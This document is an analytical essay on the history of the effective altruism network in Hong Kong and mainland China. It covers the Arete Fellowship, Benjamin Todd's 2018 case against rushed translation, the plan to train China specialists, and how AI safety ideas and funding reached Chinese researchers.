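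The Hong Kong group started at the University of Hong Kong. By late 2023 it had five core organisers, and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for community-building, funded two of them part-time. Since 2020, 107 people had taken its introductory course, or roughly 30 a year. Its fortnightly social events drew 8 to 20 people. In July 2023 it registered as a company, a step towards becoming a charity. It could operate under its own name because the mainland's overseas NGO law doesn't cover work inside Hong Kong.

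Much of the mainland network was online. 80,000 Hours' *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks* mentions a Chinese-speaking WeChat group of about 100 people and meetups in Beijing, Shanghai, Hong Kong and Taipei. These details may be old, since the guide dates China's 2017 AI plan to "last summer".

The Tianxia Forum was harder to join. Its application form asked for about 20 hours of previous engagement with global priorities research and existential risk. Applicants also needed either moderately fluent Mandarin or a job in which they spent at least a fifth of their time on China. These conditions kept discussions at a high level, but newcomers would have needed to learn the basics elsewhere first.

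### The Arete Fellowship at NYU Shanghai

The best-documented mainland programme is the Arete Fellowship at New York University's Shanghai campus. A student who had been involved in effective altruism for about 18 months founded it in September 2022, after similar fellowships had gone well at the university's New York and Abu Dhabi campuses. It ran for two semesters.

Participants met weekly for eight weeks to discuss set readings. The founder emphasized research and measurement slightly more than the movement's usual introductory course does, because NYU students tended to question claims and ask for the theory behind them. The advertisements avoided the movement's vocabulary. The founder also took advice on names, meeting places and the wording of emails.

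The founder reported these results for the final semester, which had 12 participants:

| Outcome | Participants |
|---|---|
| Completed the programme | 9 |
| Would definitely recommend it | 11 |
| Later attended one of the movement's main conferences | About 3 |
| Took a trial pledge or a pledge to give away 10% of income | About 4 |
| Became vegetarian | About 3 |
| Strongly considered a career in AI safety | 1 |

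These are good results for a student group, but they are weak evidence about careers. The exit survey went out after the school year ended, and few people answered it. Students who sign up for a course like this may already be planning to change their diet or career. The founder also didn't report how many participants were Chinese, and the university has both Chinese and international students.

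In the comments, one student asked for more material on AI. Another wanted each week's readings to include articles from outside the movement, because the movement's own articles used so much jargon. A third had started testing recommendation algorithms for bias, which is useful work on AI but not closely related to frontier safety.

The fellowship stopped partly because NYU students can spend two semesters at other campuses, so the group kept losing its organisers. The group also failed to get official approval as a club. The student committee that regulates clubs was friendly, but its concerns included foreign influence, because the group had links to the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford. The university administration encouraged the group to meet off campus or work with professors, and pressed it to merge with an existing club. The founder thought that merging with a philosophy or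 environmental club would compromise what the group stood for.

Some fellows were willing to keep the group going. The founder doubted that they could explain effective altruism without being misunderstood in a country where people have to watch what they say even in class, and advised them to reconsider. The university made the group hard to run, but the group also lost these potential successors because the founder was cautious.

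### Why Todd wanted to wait

The movement had advised that caution for years. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, set out the argument on 5 March 2018 in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (Todd, 2018). He had lived in China for almost a year and had spent the previous year studying effective altruism there.

Todd's main worry was "lock-in", meaning that a movement's first public message is very hard to correct. 80,000 Hours had learned this in Britain and America. Many people still thought it mainly told graduates to earn a lot and give it away, even though it had repeatedly said this was usually not the best option. He thought the risk was higher in China because the government might also censor a movement that made a bad first impression.

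He gave examples of how a translation could go wrong. The first Chinese name for effective altruism, 有效利他主义, used a word for altruism that implied great self-sacrifice. The name sounded foreign, and also like a political ideology, since the Chinese words for Marxism and socialism end in 主义 too. One translation of "existential risk", 生存危机, differs by a single character from 生化危机, the Chinese title of the horror game *Resident Evil*.

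Todd also thought the existing English texts were out of date. *Doing Good Better*, a popular introduction to the movement, focuses on charity and global health, but by 2018 he considered emerging technologies and global catastrophes more urgent. Chinese writers use history and old quotations more. He suggested a Chinese author might start with Mozi, a philosopher of around 400 BC who taught universal concern for all people, rather than the Australian philosopher Peter Singer.

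His last argument, which applied in any country, was that a person who gives ten times as much effort, and uses it ten times as well, does 100 times as much good. The numbers are only illustrative, but this reasoning is why he preferred a few committed people to a large audience. He proposed starting with personal conversations. Once a community had about 100 members, they could draft texts in their own language and test them on one another before publishing anything.

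One reader objected that most of this was an argument against publicity, not translation. A discussion group can read a translated article without advertising it, and can correct members' misunderstandings in person. Todd replied that people tended to translate a book or build a website and then share it widely.

Evidence from Europe supported both sides. An organiser from the German-speaking branch said the press there still presented the movement as being about donations and kept quoting Singer's views on infanticide. But a Czech organiser warned that waiting also has drawbacks. Volunteers lose interest or find other things to do, and even with a discount, a trip to a conference in Oxford would have cost him more than a month's disposable income from his academic job.

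A Chinese reader living in the West broadly agreed with Todd but pointed out a problem with personal outreach. About ten years earlier, the reader's missionary friends had found that the police monitored their meetings with local people, kept them under 20 people and sometimes harassed them. So a small private meeting might attract more official attention than a published article. The reader wasn't sure whether this still happened or would apply to effective altruists.

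Todd later softened his position in a comment under the post. He wrote that expanding into new languages was very important, and that it should be done by building a capable native-speaking team and then investing heavily. He named the Tianxia Fellowship in China as a good example. There appears to be no public record of how many people took part in that fellowship or what they did afterwards.

### The plan to train China specialists

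The alternative to outreach was a small group of experts. In *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems*, Todd and Tse (2018) argued that China mattered for many global problems, but that few effective altruists knew much about it. Brian Tse later founded Concordia AI. 80,000 Hours had commissioned several weeks of research for the guide from an unnamed expert who had studied at the University of Hong Kong and worked for J.P. Morgan. The expert was probably Tse, who did both.

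The guide called for at least ten people with three or more years of study or experience in China. About four would specialise in AI, two in biological risks and two in foreign relations. Producing them would require 30 or more people to try the path, within a network of over 100. Those who tried it could learn Chinese, work at a think tank or take a master's degree at Tsinghua or Peking University, then advise Western organisations and build links with Chinese experts. Nick Corvino of ChinaTalk took a similar route.

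The guide recommended the path to people with humanities skills and said that those with strong quantitative skills would probably do better in technical research or AI strategy, so this was never a plan to create technical research groups in China. It also preferred Chinese citizens who were already significantly involved in the movement in the West. It treated knowledge as the main bottleneck, but Corvino now thinks the main bottleneck is money.

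80,000 Hours still publishes the guide, along with a newer one on AI. It is less confident in the newer guide, partly because it has researched the subject less.

| | General guide, first published in 2018 | AI guide |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | "Recommended" | "Sometimes recommended" |
| Depth of research | Medium | Shallow |
| Best suited to | People with an interest in China and humanities skills | Depends on the role: technical researchers, policy researchers, translators |
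| Translation | Warns against hurried translation and mass outreach | Lists "translation and publication advising" as a possible career |
| Chinese work on long-term AI safety | Finds no organisation explicitly devoted to it | Names several bodies that publish it |

In its newer guide, 80,000 Hours suggests jobs inside Chinese AI companies, though mainly under managers who already care about the risks. It warns that such a job could speed up AI development, and that time spent in China may make it harder to get an American security clearance. It expects the typical person on this path to have little impact, but recommends the path because a few people might have a very large impact.

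The number of specialists has probably grown. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2021 that around 100 people were working full-time on AI coordination between China and the West. It assumed that fewer than 1,000 people worked in AI governance worldwide and that fewer than 10 percent of them did such work, so the estimate is closer to an upper limit than a count.

### Did caution hold the field back?

Critics say the network became so discreet that people who wanted to help couldn't find it. In February 2023 someone asked on the Effective Altruism Forum for a list of groups in China, having found none online. They were advised to go through personal connections, and the name of the best person to ask was removed for privacy.

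That July, a student in Shanghai wrote that there seemed to be no effective altruism groups in China and offered to start a national one. The student had followed the movement for two years and had one or two contacts, who didn't seem very available. But the Arete Fellowship had finished its second semester in the same city a couple of months earlier. Readers downvoted the post, and one commenter suggested that Todd's 2018 argument might be the reason.

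Caution also seems to have delayed Chinese-language introductions to effective altruism. In late 2023, more than five years after Todd's post, the Hong Kong group was still looking into translating material. One critic on the forum blamed Todd's caution for years of delay. Todd thought his post had had some influence, because people still asked him about it.

Books and papers on AI safety were less affected. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book on how to keep advanced AI under human control, had a Chinese edition by 2021. Concordia also translated material on AI safety, as did Zhu Xiaohu of the alignment group CSAGI. A Chinese student who wanted to learn about alignment in 2022 could therefore read about it in Chinese, but may not have been able to find a teacher or a job in the field.

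The 2018 plan didn't aim to produce a technical field, and slow translation of introductory material wouldn't have stopped a donor from paying three researchers. This weakens the claim that caution explains why Lao Mein saw no such field in 2023. The stronger criticism is that the network chose the wrong priority. It spent years preparing people to advise Western organisations, when it could have put some of that effort into finding technical researchers in China and helping them get paid.

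### The missed-contact theory

Zhu's group would have been an obvious candidate for such help. In *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, Lao Mein said he still hadn't worked out why Chinese effective altruists weren't funding its founder. He offered the guess that each side assumed the other would already have been in touch if funding was needed.

A comment under his post is one piece of evidence for this. After Zhu's group mentioned its lack of money, the commenter asked whether it had approached the effective altruists in China, who had said they would be interested in funding it. If the commenter was right, the group needed money and had willing donors, but had not yet made a deal with them.

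But this doesn't show what either side had assumed. The donors might have read the group's work and had doubts, or they might have had no legal way to fund the group. Zhu might have already asked and been refused. There appears to be no public record of what happened after the comment. Emails between Zhu and the possible donors from before April 2023 would show what each side had assumed, if either published them.

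The theory is plausible because the network relied on private introductions. A public call for applications would have cost little and made such a misunderstanding much less likely, but it would have drawn public attention to foreign-linked money in China.

### The case for discretion

Defenders of the cautious approach can point to legal and political risks. 80,000 Hours warned in the general guide that the government is often wary of non-governmental groups that seek grassroots change, and that a blacklisting would be almost impossible to reverse. China's law on overseas NGOs had taken effect only a year before the guide appeared. A link to Oxford was enough to raise concerns about a reading group of about a dozen students at NYU Shanghai.

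A public failure could also have damaged AI safety itself. If officials had come to see it as a foreign movement's cause, Chinese scientists who raised the same concerns might have been easier to dismiss. Lao Mein, a critic of the network, shared this worry. He wrote that AI safety in China should quickly distance itself from effective altruism, and thought it a very bad sign that the few people working on AI safety there were clustered around the movement.

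Lao Mein and Todd agreed that importing effective altruism into China unchanged would fail. Todd wanted to adapt it slowly, while Lao Mein wanted to leave it out and pay engineers to do technical work.

There appears to be no public case of the Chinese authorities acting against an effective altruist group. This may be because the groups were discreet, or because officials never cared much about a few reading groups. Discretion can also backfire, because a group that seems to hide a foreign connection may look worse than one that admits it. The Arete Fellowship left the movement's vocabulary out of its advertisements, but the link to Oxford still came up when it applied for approval.

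Defenders can also argue that the network's influence is hidden because its members moved on to other organisations. Tse is the clearest example. If he was the expert in the 2018 guide, as seems likely, he had worked on projects for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and for Open Philanthropy before Concordia. Concordia may be the network's most important result if the 2018 effort helped Tse to start it. But he might have founded something similar anyway, and one success is weak evidence of how the other people on the path fared.

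### Money, training, introductions and ideas

Money is the easiest kind of support to measure, but it is also the kind with the least evidence in mainland AI safety. The known payments were small. Two organisers in Hong Kong received part-time pay, and one person was funded, under Todd's oversight, to research China full-time and advise Western organisations. Large foreign grants for China-related AI safety work went to organisations outside the mainland. The Arete Fellowship's founder didn't say what it cost or who paid for it.

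Donors close to the movement did pay for animal welfare work in China. The general guide lists ten animal welfare organisations with a Chinese interest, all of which had received grants from Coefficient Giving. One of them, Britain's Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, worked with a Chinese government agency on China's first comprehensive animal welfare standards. This shows that these donors were willing to fund work involving China. In animal welfare they had established organisations to fund, which AI safety lacked.

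Training is better documented. The Hong Kong course and one semester at NYU Shanghai had 119 participants in total, but attendance doesn't show how many entered AI safety. One of the 12 NYU Shanghai students considered doing so. The same rate in Hong Kong would mean about nine people considering it, but with a sample of 12, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to nearly 40 percent. The organisers could find out how many entered the field by asking all 119 where they work now.

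Introductions are rarely recorded, so the evidence of how well the network connected people consists of examples. Concordia's lecture series introduced a Chinese audience to well-known Western alignment researchers in 2022 or shortly before, and the Tianxia Forum presumably connected people who wouldn't have met otherwise. But the student in Shanghai couldn't find other members, and the network may have missed a chance to make contact with Zhu. It probably worked well for people who already knew someone in it.

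Ideas spread furthest, though often without the network's help. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher whose work on existential risk strongly influenced effective altruism, spoke in June 2017 at an AI congress in Tianjin co-hosted by the Ministry of Science and Technology. The 2021 paper on artificial general intelligence by Huang Tiejun and his co-authors summarised approaches to alignment from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. That year, Huang and Zhang Hongjiang, who chaired the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, endorsed the Chinese edition of *Human Compatible*.

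In March 2023, a Chinese academic newspaper published an article on existential risk from AI by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and a co-author. The newspaper had approached them after they wrote about the subject for *Time*. The co-author thought that leading Chinese decision-makers and intellectuals read Western publications like *Time*.

Western ideas about AI risk reached senior Chinese scientists, mostly through books, conferences and the press, but there is no good evidence that these scientists also took an interest in effective altruism. They could accept Bostrom's arguments about AI without agreeing with the movement on charity, careers or the moral importance of future people.

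### What remains in 2025 and 2026

The most visible activity is now in the West. *Fellowship, Oxford China Policy Lab*, a notice on the movement's opportunities board, advertised three months of part-time training on AI, emerging technologies and US–China relations. Applications were due by 15 November 2025 and were open only to Oxford graduate students and researchers affiliated with the university. The board's description listed more engagement with effective altruism as one benefit, but this doesn't show that the lab itself identifies with the movement. The board also advertised the Yenching Academy master's at Peking University, with a January 2026 deadline, so at least part of the 2018 route is still in use.

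Interest had already moved towards policy by 2024. Over about five months that year, members added 18 posts to the EA Forum's *China* topic page. Two were about organising students in China, and most of the others were about AI or US-China relations.

There appears to be no public account from 2025 or 2026 of how many people the Hong Kong group, the China Global Priorities Group or the Tianxia Forum still reach. They may have closed, or they may be operating privately, which some of the region's projects already preferred in 2023.

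No AI safety organisation in mainland China appears to describe itself publicly as effective altruist. Concordia AI, whose founder has the clearest ties to the movement, calls itself a social enterprise. This may be a tactful choice of words or a real change of outlook, and outsiders can't tell which. The label is of little use in China either way, since it can't bring in state grants or customers and could worry officials.
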